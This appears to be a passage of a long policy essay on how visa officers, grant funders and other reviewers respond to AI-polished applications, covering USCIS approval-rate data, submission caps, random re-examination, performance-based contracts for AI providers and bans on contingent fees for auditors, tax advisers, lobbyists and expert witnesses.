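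### Falling approval rates for US visas

USCIS publishes counts of its decisions on EB-2 NIW petitions. Locke Immigration's *EB-2 NIW Approval Rates* uses them to calculate annual approval rates, dividing approvals by the total of approvals and denials. Fiscal years begin in October.

| Fiscal year | Petitions received | Approved | Denied | Approval rate | Pending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
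| 2022 | 21,973 | 10,316 | 468 | 95.7% | 18,599 |
| 2023 | 39,803 | 31,889 | 8,172 | 79.6% | 19,117 |
| 2024 | 63,549 | 27,526 | 11,256 | 71.0% | 44,093 |
| 2025 | 66,276 | 19,532 | 15,863 | 55.2% | 74,392 |
| 2026, to June | 40,363 | 9,238 | 9,585 | 49.1% | 96,297 |

As Locke Immigration points out, the counts don't show why the rate fell. The timing only loosely fits the explanation that officers became stricter in response to a flood of AI-written petitions. The rate had already dropped 16 points in fiscal 2023, which began two months before ChatGPT came out, and up to 46% of that year's decisions were on petitions already waiting when the year began. The starting point may also be unusually high. A USCIS fact sheet posted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2024) uses a different count, which implies rates of 85% to 91% from 2018 to 2022.

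An increase in weak petitions could explain a fall of this size without any change in officers' standards. If the number of approvable petitions had stayed at its 2023 level of about 31,700, the approval rate for the 66,276 petitions received in 2025 would have been about 48%. Nobody has shown that the extra petitions were mostly weak, or that people filed them because of AI.

Other visa categories make AI drafting look even less likely as the main cause. According to Espinoza Jaen, the EB-1A approval rate fell for six quarters in a row, while the O-1 rate stayed above 90%. The NIW rate hit a low of 35.7% in the summer of 2025 and then rose for three quarters. Law firms can use the same AI tools for all three, so AI drafting alone can't explain such different trends. A change in government policy is a more natural explanation for the EB-1A decline. Political Wire's *Denials Soar for ‘Extraordinary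 Ability’ Visa Program* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that dates the change to Donald Trump's presidency. USCIS also issued new NIW guidance in January 2025, but the NIW rate had already been falling for two years.

### Asking for harder evidence

Lawyers now tell immigration applicants to rely less on fine writing. Mondaq recommends measurable results, evidence that others have adopted the work, and independent letters about specific contributions. The Insightful Immigration Blog warns that AI can produce polished but superficial letters, which USCIS may be able to detect.

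This is a sensible response when polished prose is easy to produce, because an officer can check whether a hospital uses someone's method. It is harder on people whose best work is recent or confidential, or whose field leaves few records. Officers can also go too far. In *Mukherji v. Miller*, in January 2026, a federal court ordered USCIS to approve an EB-1A petition after the agency had conceded that the applicant met five of the ten criteria, two more than required. USCIS had also applied a second, overall judgment of merit, and the court questioned whether it had adopted that step properly. In *Why Does USCIS Keep Misreading the Law*, RN Law Group accuses officers of inventing requirements for almost every criterion. The firm represents applicants, so it is hardly neutral, and one court case doesn't show how common the problem is.

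USCIS has also made it less certain that petitioners will get a chance to fix an incomplete petition. It previously told officers to ask for more evidence, or warn of a coming denial, when a petition was incomplete. Under its August 2026 policy, *Evidence, Requests for Evidence, and Notices of Intent to Deny*, officers may deny a petition that lacks required initial evidence without asking first. The agency says this will discourage frivolous and placeholder filings, and it doesn't mention AI. The change came after the period in the table, so it can't have caused the fall.

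### Sorting applications with AI

Officers can also use AI to get through long files. A USCIS tool labels scanned pages to help them find the documents they need. Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS’s Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes a government inventory, reports that the tool saved about 24 million page scrolls between September 2021 and May 2022. The rate of cases decided within 30 days nearly doubled over the same period. If AI lets suppliers write longer petitions, a tool like this can save officers some of the extra time needed to review them.

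Another tool looks for similar passages in different applications, which may point to fraud. USCIS uses it in humanitarian programs, and there is no sign that it does so for work-based petitions. If it did, the tool might catch copied recommendation letters, but it would also flag honest clients of a law firm that reuses its templates. A dishonest supplier could also have AI reword each letter to avoid detection.

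The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* (2026) blames AI at USCIS for more evidence requests and denials, though the government says human officers make all final decisions. A mislabeled page could well lead an officer to ask for a document that is already in the file. But the firm's evidence is a simultaneous rise in AI use and denials, along with reports from lawyers, and USCIS has not published error rates. The page-labeling tool was already in use in fiscal 2022, when officers approved nearly all National Interest Waiver (NIW) petitions.

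In December 2025 USCIS announced a center that will use AI to help look for security threats and fraud, including in cases the agency has already approved (USCIS's *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Establishes New Center to Strengthen Immigration Screening* (2025)). This screening could catch a forged award, but not an honest petition that makes modest work sound important.

Applicants adapt to automated sorting too. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another agency in the same department, began using AI to screen job applicants' resumes in January 2026 and had retired the tool by July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) notes that candidates rework their resumes to include whatever such tools look for. Better-qualified people who don't know to do this can lose out.

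### Limiting how many applications people can send

When submissions take more effort to review than to write, a reviewer can limit their number. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, announced in July 2025 that it would accept at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. It had seen researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round, and thought AI might have written some of them. Under the limit, a weak application uses up one of the researcher's six chances to propose a better idea, even if the draft took no effort to write.

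The limit hurts researchers who have more than six good ideas in a year or expect to need many attempts. Because it applies to each person, it wouldn't stop a company from preparing one weak application for each of a thousand clients. Most visa petitions come from people who file only once or twice anyway.

Freelancer.com limits bids too, but it sells larger allowances. In the months Cui and colleagues studied, members could send 6 bids a month for free, 50 for $4.99 or 100 for $8.95. The AI letter writer came with the $8.95 plan, so the members who could send the most bids could also write them with the least effort. Even with these limits, jobs attracted an average of 51 bids.

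### Meeting the applicant

A reviewer can also test people where they can't use AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI. Yao linked some of them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly and instead looked for a pattern that AI help would probably leave, in which people solve more problems at the first attempt and need fewer quick fixes.

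A stronger pattern went with slightly slower improvement among users who hadn't reached either contest, but had no clear link to improvement among those who had. Among recent users who reached the college contest, a larger shift toward the pattern went with somewhat higher team scores, though this result is borderline. One explanation is that some people learn from AI while others let it do the work, and that their practice records look the same but supervised contest results can distinguish them. Yao cites an experiment in which high school students with ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse on exams taken without it.

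An interview could show a visa officer whether an applicant understands the work in the petition, but not whether anyone else finds the work important. One-hour interviews for all 96,297 pending NIW petitions would occupy about 48 full-time officers for a year, not counting preparation or interpreters. Interviews also favor confident speakers, so persuasiveness would again influence decisions.

### How stricter review sells more polish

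If persuasion helps weak work pass, a reviewer's simplest response is to raise the standard. For example, a reviewer who scores petitions out of 100 might raise the pass mark if a polishing service adds 12 points without improving the underlying case.

| Petition | Score without polish | Score with polish | Result at a bar of 65 | Result at a bar of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70 | 82 | Passes either way | Passes only with polish |
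| Weak | 55 | 67 | Passes only with polish | Fails either way |

With 1,000 good applicants and 200 weak ones, a passing score of 65 gives only the weak applicants a reason to buy the service. At $3,000 each, they spend $600,000 and get 200 false approvals. Raising the passing score to 75 to counter the service prevents all 200, but every good applicant then needs to buy it. Together they spend $3 million, five times what the supplier earned at the lower score.

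Each false approval the reviewer prevents costs the good applicants $15,000. That may be worth paying to keep a dangerous device off the market, but it seems like a lot to prevent a mediocre research grant. If AI brings the price of polish down to $20, the total cost is trivial, and the people who suffer are good applicants who don't know they need polish or think buying it would be dishonest.

Qian and Yu find that what applicants spend on manipulation can approach the whole value of being accepted. An employer that ignores those costs has no reason to drop a report requirement, even when the reports no longer affect whom it hires.

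*When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (Müller, 2026) describes the same spiral in European research grants. When some applicants hire professional writers to fit their proposals to the scoring criteria, others feel they have to do the same. Overloaded reviewers, who often work in other fields, then rely more on how a proposal looks. Some firms advertise a 65% success rate for one European program, about three times the average. They may achieve this by choosing strong clients, as immigration firms with refund guarantees do. Müller draws on almost four decades of writing and judging proposals but doesn't measure how much of the spending is wasted.

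The new USCIS policy could push honest applicants the same way. Someone who prepared their own petition and forgot a required document could once expect a letter asking for it. Now the officer may deny the petition without asking, so even someone with a strong case has more reason to pay a firm that knows what to include.

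## Contract terms and review rules that tie payment to quality

A client or reviewer can make bad work less profitable without raising the standard for passing, by changing how much the supplier can earn or lose from it. Raising the standard makes good applicants pay for polish too.

| Term | Failure it addresses | Who has to enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back part of the fee | Faults that appear after approval | Client | The supplier waits for its money |
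| Repayment if approval is reversed | False approvals that come to light | Client | The supplier carries the risk for years |
| Random re-examination | False approvals that nobody complains about | Reviewer | Second checks, and some mistaken penalties |
| Submission fee or deposit | Worthless work that costs little to submit | Reviewer | Puts off some good applicants |
| Cap on attempts | Resubmitting until something passes | Reviewer | Shuts out people with many good submissions |
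| Disclosure of the fee | A reviewer who doesn't know what the supplier stands to gain | Reviewer | Extra suspicion of honest suppliers |

A client who wants only the approval has little reason to ask for any of these, so the reviewer will often have to insist on them.

### Holdbacks and repayment

Suppose a homeowner pays an electrician $4,000 when the inspector signs off and another $1,000 a year later if none of the wiring has failed. If careful work inside the walls lowers the chance of a failure that year by 20 percentage points, it raises the electrician's expected pay by $200. The increase is close to zero if bad joints usually take ten years to fail. A longer wait would catch more bad joints, but it would also delay the electrician's payment and give the homeowner more time to falsely claim a failure.

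According to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents suggests paying a recruiting system one amount for each candidate who passes screening and another for each one the company hires. Passing a weak candidate whom the company then rejects would bring in only the first payment.

Chugg and colleagues show that a contract that pays in installments, and can't take money back if the evidence score later falls, has to be less generous than one that pays only at the end. Suppose entry costs the supplier $20. A contract that pays only at the end can pay $20 times the final score, or $2,000 for a score of 100, without making worthless work profitable on average. Under one of the installment schedules they consider, the supplier would have received $180 by the time the score reached 100. The payer could still offer $2,000 at that score, but only by paying nothing at any other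 score.

A repayment clause is meant to recover money already paid to a supplier. It would have helped employers who had to return a pandemic tax credit after a promoter had taken a fifth of it. Once the tax agency demanded the money, those employers had good reason to pursue the promoter, if the promoter still existed. But they had no reason to prompt that demand, so a repayment clause depends on someone other than the buyer checking approved work.

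### Random re-examination

Suppose the reviewer picks approved submissions at random and has someone check them again. A worthless submission wins approval with probability α and earns the supplier F. With probability r, the second check takes place and costs the supplier D. If the second check always recognizes worthless work, sending it in does not pay when

α(F − rD) ≤ c

where c is again the cost of preparing the submission. Take the $20 draft, with a $5,000 fee and a 5% false-approval rate, and let D be $20,000, made up of the returned fee and a $15,000 penalty. Dividing $20 by 5% gives $400, so F − rD can be at most $400. The expected penalty, rD, must then be at least $4,600, and the reviewer has to re-examine at least 23% of approvals.

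| Situation | Share of approvals to re-examine |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 23% |
| The draft costs nothing | 25% |
| Better persuasion doubles the false-approval rate to 10% | 24% |
| The second check catches half of false approvals | 46% |
| The second check catches a fifth of them | No share is enough |
| The supplier can pay only $10,000 | 46% |
| The supplier only has to return the $5,000 fee | 92% |
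| The supplier can pay only $4,000 | No share is enough |

Cheaper drafts and better persuasion hardly change the answer. If rD is at least F, a worthless submission can't make money on average, even if the draft is free and the first reviewer approves everything. Relying on a stricter first review instead would require the reviewer to approve fewer than one in 250 worthless $20 drafts. Re-examination therefore suits the problem that AI creates, provided the second check works and the supplier can pay.

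Both conditions are hard to meet. The second check's value depends on how much worthless work it catches among submissions that have already fooled a reviewer. A second reviewer who reads the same file may believe the same inflated letter. A visa officer could instead call the hospital that supposedly uses the applicant's method, much as the researchers in New Delhi gave license holders a driving test. Calling takes longer than reading the letter. If each check cost $500, re-examining 230 of every 1,000 approvals would cost $115,000, or $115 per approval.

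Doubling the penalty would let the reviewer make half as many checks, but fewer suppliers could pay it. The reviewer could demand the money in advance. If a supplier borrowed $20,000 at 10% a year to cover a six-month deposit on each case, the interest would be $1,000, a fifth of its fee. A large firm could probably get better terms from an insurer. A new firm might not find an insurer, and if it did, it would worry less about the penalty unless a failed check raised its premium.

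Honest suppliers would also pay for the reviewer's mistakes. If the second check wrongly rejected 5% of good work, an honest supplier in the starting case would lose an average of $230 per approval (0.23 × 0.05 × $20,000). It would probably pass this cost on to clients and would certainly want a right of appeal. Still, random checks are the only one of these terms that reaches false approvals neither the client nor the supplier will report, and the repeat checks in Gujarat were part of a package that worked.

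### Deposits, caps and disclosure

A reviewer can also charge suppliers for each submission. In the same example, a $230 fee would raise the cost of a worthless submission to the $250 it earns on average. A deposit that the supplier gets back on approval would have to be about $242, because 5% of worthless submissions would recover it. The deposit would be much less expensive for suppliers of good work, who would lose $48 on average for a submission with an 80% chance of approval, compared with $230 under the fee.

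A deposit works only if the supplier pays it. If the client pays, a supplier whose draft cost $20 still risks only $20. The required deposit also rises as suppliers get better at persuading evaluators to approve bad work. If the false-approval rate doubled to 10%, the deposit would have to be $533, while the share of approvals to re-examine would barely change. Deposits also deter honest people who can't spare the money, which is one reason curl's founder doesn't want to charge for bug reports.

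A cap on attempts doesn't remove the incentive to submit worthless work, because the first $20 attempt already earns $230 on average. A supplier would use up its allowance and then stop. Limiting each case to three independent attempts would still cut its chance of approval from 51%, after 14 attempts, to 14%, but the reviewer would have to recognize a case resubmitted under another name. A cap on each supplier would be easier to enforce but would hurt a large firm with good clients, so the allowance should probably grow with the supplier's record.

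Disclosing the fee helps the reviewer decide how many approvals to re-examine. If a failed check leads to a $20,000 loss, the reviewer should re-examine 8% of approvals when the fee is $2,000 and 48% when it is $10,000. A reviewer who knew that only 300 of 1,000 approved cases involved a $5,000 contingent fee could check 69 of those 300 instead of 230 of all 1,000. But a supplier could hide the contingent part of the fee in a bonus or a separate consulting contract, much as curl's reporters stopped admitting that they had used AI.

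### Contracts designed for AI output

A buyer of AI-written text has a simpler problem than a visa officer, because the buyer chooses the test and wants the work to be good. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) considers a provider that charges by the token and can secretly use a cheaper model than the client expects. It proposes scoring each answer automatically and paying according to the score.

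Suppose 60% of a good model's answers pass a test, compared with 40% of a cheap model's, and the good model costs the provider one cent more per answer. If the client pays only for answers that pass, using the good model raises the provider's chance of payment by 20 percentage points. The client must therefore pay at least five cents per pass to cover the extra cent. At that price, the client would pay an average of three cents per answer from the good model. If the pass rates were only five points apart, the client would have to pay at least 20 cents per pass.

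This is closely related to a statistical test of which model wrote the answer. The test can mistake the cheap model for the good one or the good one for the cheap one, and here each error rate is 40%. Saig and his coauthors prove that the smallest possible maximum payment is the good model's extra cost divided by one minus the sum of those error rates, which again gives five cents (1 ÷ 0.2). With several cheap models, the calculation uses the one hardest to tell from the good model.

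The client needs to know how often each model earns each score and an upper limit on the difference in cost between models, but not the provider's exact costs. The theory also rules out negative payments, so a provider can lose its fee but never owes a penalty.

Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from existing test results for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 models and their coding versions, with the largest as the target. The payment needed for programming tasks was about 15% higher when the exact costs were unknown. The easier of two sets of programming problems needed the more expensive contract because the models' pass rates were closer together on it. For conversations that another AI model scored from 1 to 10, some of the best contracts paid nothing for the lowest score, a basic amount for most answers and extra for the highest score.

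No provider worked under these contracts, and the benchmark questions were much narrower than what real clients ask. The theory also assumes that the provider can't tune its answers to the scoring system. A provider that could do so would have the same incentive as a supplier who studies a visa officer's past decisions.

Good scoring is expensive, so Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) added a cheap first check in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*. The contract specifies which results of that check lead to a closer inspection and what the provider earns in each case. Their experiment with short and long answers, described earlier, assumed that each answer judged better than a reference was worth $2 to the user.

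A second analysis used results from six OpenAI models on 500 real software problems. The client ran two tests on the code and could pay to run eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the best contract was to run them on code that had passed both of the first two. As they became more expensive, it became better to run them on code that had failed both, and eventually to skip them. Among the numbers of tests compared, three at the start and 17 in reserve worked best for these models. The calculation treated the two rounds of tests as independent, so the best contract had to pay for only one combination of results.

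The cost of inspection can also cancel out the entire gain from a deal. In one example, good work is worth $2 to the client and costs the provider $1, but telling it apart from worthless work costs another $1. The client therefore gains nothing, whichever contract it picks.

A client that pays only for good answers found by random inspection can always save money by inspecting fewer answers and paying more for each good one. For example, inspecting 5% of answers and paying $20 for each good one gives the provider the same average income as inspecting 10% and paying $10, but halves the client's inspection costs. The client could save again by inspecting 2.5% and paying $40, and so on without limit, so there is no best contract. In practice, the payments would eventually become too large for any client to afford and too rare for most providers to accept.

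Saig and colleagues suggest two alternatives. In the first, the client cannot promise a particular inspection rate, so it has to be willing to inspect when the time comes. In the second, the contract allows inspections only to reduce the payment. This is close to a refund after a failed re-examination, and it limits the supplier's loss to its fee. In the $20 visa example, that limit raised the share of approvals that had to be re-examined to 92%. A supplier choosing between two real models has more to lose than one sending in worthless drafts, so lighter inspection may be enough in that case.

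These contracts influence the company that chooses the model, because the company gets the money. Telling the model about the money seems to do little. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gave two models 60 tasks with checkable answers, in 240 runs, and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources that the system gave the models raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That improvement came from the resources, so it doesn't show that a model works harder for a reward.

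It is also unclear who could get such terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few AI companies come to dominate the market, only clients with enough bargaining power will be able to negotiate payment by results. A hospital group might have that power, but a visa applicant almost certainly wouldn't.

### Bans for auditors

Lawmakers and professional bodies sometimes forbid contingent fees instead of trying to tie them to quality. Auditors are the clearest case because the auditor is the reviewer. If an audit firm earns a share of the tax it saves a client and then audits the accounts that include the saving, it has a financial stake in what its audit concludes.

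In October 2006 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, barred auditors from charging the companies they audit a contingent fee for any service. It also barred them from selling those companies aggressive tax strategies and from doing the personal taxes of executives involved in financial reporting.

Most studies of the limits on auditors' tax services have found no improvement in audits. In *Did the PCAOB's restrictions on auditors' tax services improve audit quality?*, Lennox (2016) compared companies that sharply cut the tax services they bought from their auditors with companies the rules barely affected. Accounting errors and auditors' warnings that a company might fail changed similarly in both groups. *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* (2025) also found no detectable effect on subtler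 problems, such as profits that just beat the previous year's, in 20,043 company-years of accounts from 2002 to 2009.

Notbohm and Valencia (2021), in *Audit quality effects of the PCAOB's 2006 tax service restrictions*, did find an improvement among companies that were audited by one of the four biggest firms, had spent at least $100,000 on tax services, and then cut that spending by at least 75%. An effect is most plausible in these companies. But repeatedly narrowing the group after earlier studies found nothing also makes a chance finding more likely.

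This work provides little evidence about contingent fees. The three rules took effect together, and the researchers identified affected companies by how much they had spent on tax services rather than by how they had paid. The contingent-fee rule mainly closed loopholes in earlier restrictions. If few auditors still charged such fees by 2006, even a good ban would have changed little.

### Tax work and *Ridgely v. Lew*

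US tax authorities worried that advisers who take a share of the savings might claim too much and hope to avoid an audit, since the IRS accepts most returns without one. From 1994 the rules for tax professionals prohibited contingent fees for preparing original income tax returns but allowed them for amended returns and refund claims. In 2007 the IRS extended the ban to most refund claims. It still allowed contingent fees for work on an IRS examination or in court, which fits the reason for the rule because the IRS or the court is already checking the claim.

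Gerald Ridgely, an accountant who said the ban had cost him clients, sued to challenge it as it applied to refund claims that advisers file before any audit begins. The law let the Treasury regulate "the practice of representatives" who appear before it. In *Ridgely v. Lew* (2014), docketed as *Ryan, LLC et al v. Geithner et al*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that an accountant who only prepares and files a claim doesn't yet represent anyone, because there is no dispute with the IRS at that stage. The court followed *Loving v. IRS*, an appeals court decision from earlier that year about people who prepare tax returns.

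The judge struck down the ban for these claims without deciding whether contingent fees were a good idea. Berry (2014) reported in *IRS Concedes Defeat on Circular 230 Contingent Fees* that the IRS chose not to appeal. The agency could still restrict the fee once an examiner was involved but not before, which is roughly the opposite of what would be useful. Still, the old ban might not have stopped the promoters of the pandemic credit, since it applied only to lawyers, accountants and certain other tax professionals, and a promoter didn't have to be one.

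In December 2024 the Treasury and the IRS proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would classify charging a contingent fee for an original return, an amended return or a refund claim as "disreputable conduct", for which the Treasury could suspend or disbar a professional. The agencies argue that this power covers a person's fitness to practice in general, so it applies whether or not the person was representing a client at the time. The accountants' institute and many state boards already forbid their members to charge such fees for some or all of this work.

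The proposal explains why these fees tempt advisers but doesn't estimate how many bad claims a ban would prevent. Comparing error rates in refund claims before and after the 2014 ruling would be a fairer test than anything in the audit studies. Britain has made progress against bad research claims without a ban.

### Lobbyists and expert witnesses

More than 40 US states and the District of Columbia prohibit contingent fees for lobbying, according to *When Hiring a Lobbyist, Beware of Contingent Fee Restrictions* (2022). The bans generally cover fees that depend on passing a law, changing a regulation or winning a public contract. AALEP's *Regulating Lobbying Contingency or Success Fees* summarizes several old cases in which the US Supreme Court reasoned that a lobbyist paid only for success may be tempted to use any means to achieve it.

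Re-examination wouldn't help much here because, unlike an inspector checking wiring against a code, a second reviewer has no agreed standard for calling a new law a false approval. That makes a ban more attractive, although lobbying is hard to define. According to *Contingency Fees Prohibited*, from Ohio's Joint Legislative Ethics Committee, the state exempts ordinary sales commissions, provided that others in the company earn commissions too and don't lobby. Somebody selling software to a state agency can therefore do something that looks a lot like lobbying and still be paid by results.

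New York can fine someone who violates its ban on contingent lobbying fees up to $10,000 or the value of the fee, whichever is greater (FindLaw, *LEG § 1-k. Contingent retainer*). A fine no larger than the fee deters people only if they are almost certain to be caught, so the criminal charge that comes with it probably matters more. Iowa Administrative Code's *Contingency fee lobbying prohibited* (2026) forbids both offering and accepting a contingent fee for lobbying the executive branch, so the client also has a reason to refuse.

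Courts in most of the United States consider it improper to pay an expert witness a contingent fee. The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 668* explains that such a fee would tempt the witness to slant the testimony. A jury often can't judge a valuation or a medical opinion for itself and has to rely on the expert's honesty.

Several ethics opinions address how far the ban on paying expert witnesses based on a case's outcome extends. Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Opinion 553* describes a company that would receive half of any property tax saved in a lawsuit and offered one of its own appraisers as the expert. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* says a lawyer can't avoid the ban by hiring the expert through an agency whose fee depends on the outcome. But the North Carolina State Bar's *2022 Formal Ethics Opinion 5* found that its rules for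 lawyers didn't govern a contingent-fee contract between a client and a public insurance adjuster, who helps policyholders with their claims.

Breaking the rule doesn't necessarily keep the testimony out, either. Colorado's Supreme Court left that decision to the trial judge, according to Lexvisio's *Contingency fee testimony allowed Colorado Supreme Court rules*. A lawyer might therefore be disciplined for the payment while the client still benefits from the testimony.

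### Clients who can't pay up front

The main argument against banning contingency fees is that some people with good cases have no other way to pay. An injured worker with $500 in savings can't hire a lawyer by the hour, and may struggle to borrow the money because the injury has stopped their wages. When states capped contingency fees, lawyers seem to have turned away some valid claims, and a ban would presumably lead them to turn away more.

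The reviewer in the earlier example sees 1,000 good submissions and 2,000 worthless ones, and approves 80% of the good ones and 5% of the worthless ones. A ban on contingent fees that stopped every worthless submission would prevent 100 false approvals. If it also kept out 100 good applicants who couldn't pay in advance, it would deny them 80 approvals they deserved. That may be justified for medical devices, where one bad approval can hurt thousands of people, but it is much harder to defend for disability benefits. A real ban also wouldn't stop all the worthless submissions, because almost anyone can afford a $20 draft without a contingent fee.

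The argument is weak for auditors, whose public-company clients can pay by the hour. It is stronger for expert witnesses, because a poor plaintiff needs one as much as a rich plaintiff does. Traditionally, the plaintiff's lawyer may advance the expert's ordinary fee and risk not getting it back, so the client gets an expert whose pay doesn't depend on who wins.

Other markets could separate the risk from the work in the same way. An insurer could refund a visa applicant's $10,000 legal fee after a denial, while the lawyer kept the fee either way. With an 80% chance of approval, the insurance would cost at least $2,000. The lawyer would have less reason to oversell the petition, but also less reason to work on it. The insurer would want to see the file before agreeing to cover the fee.
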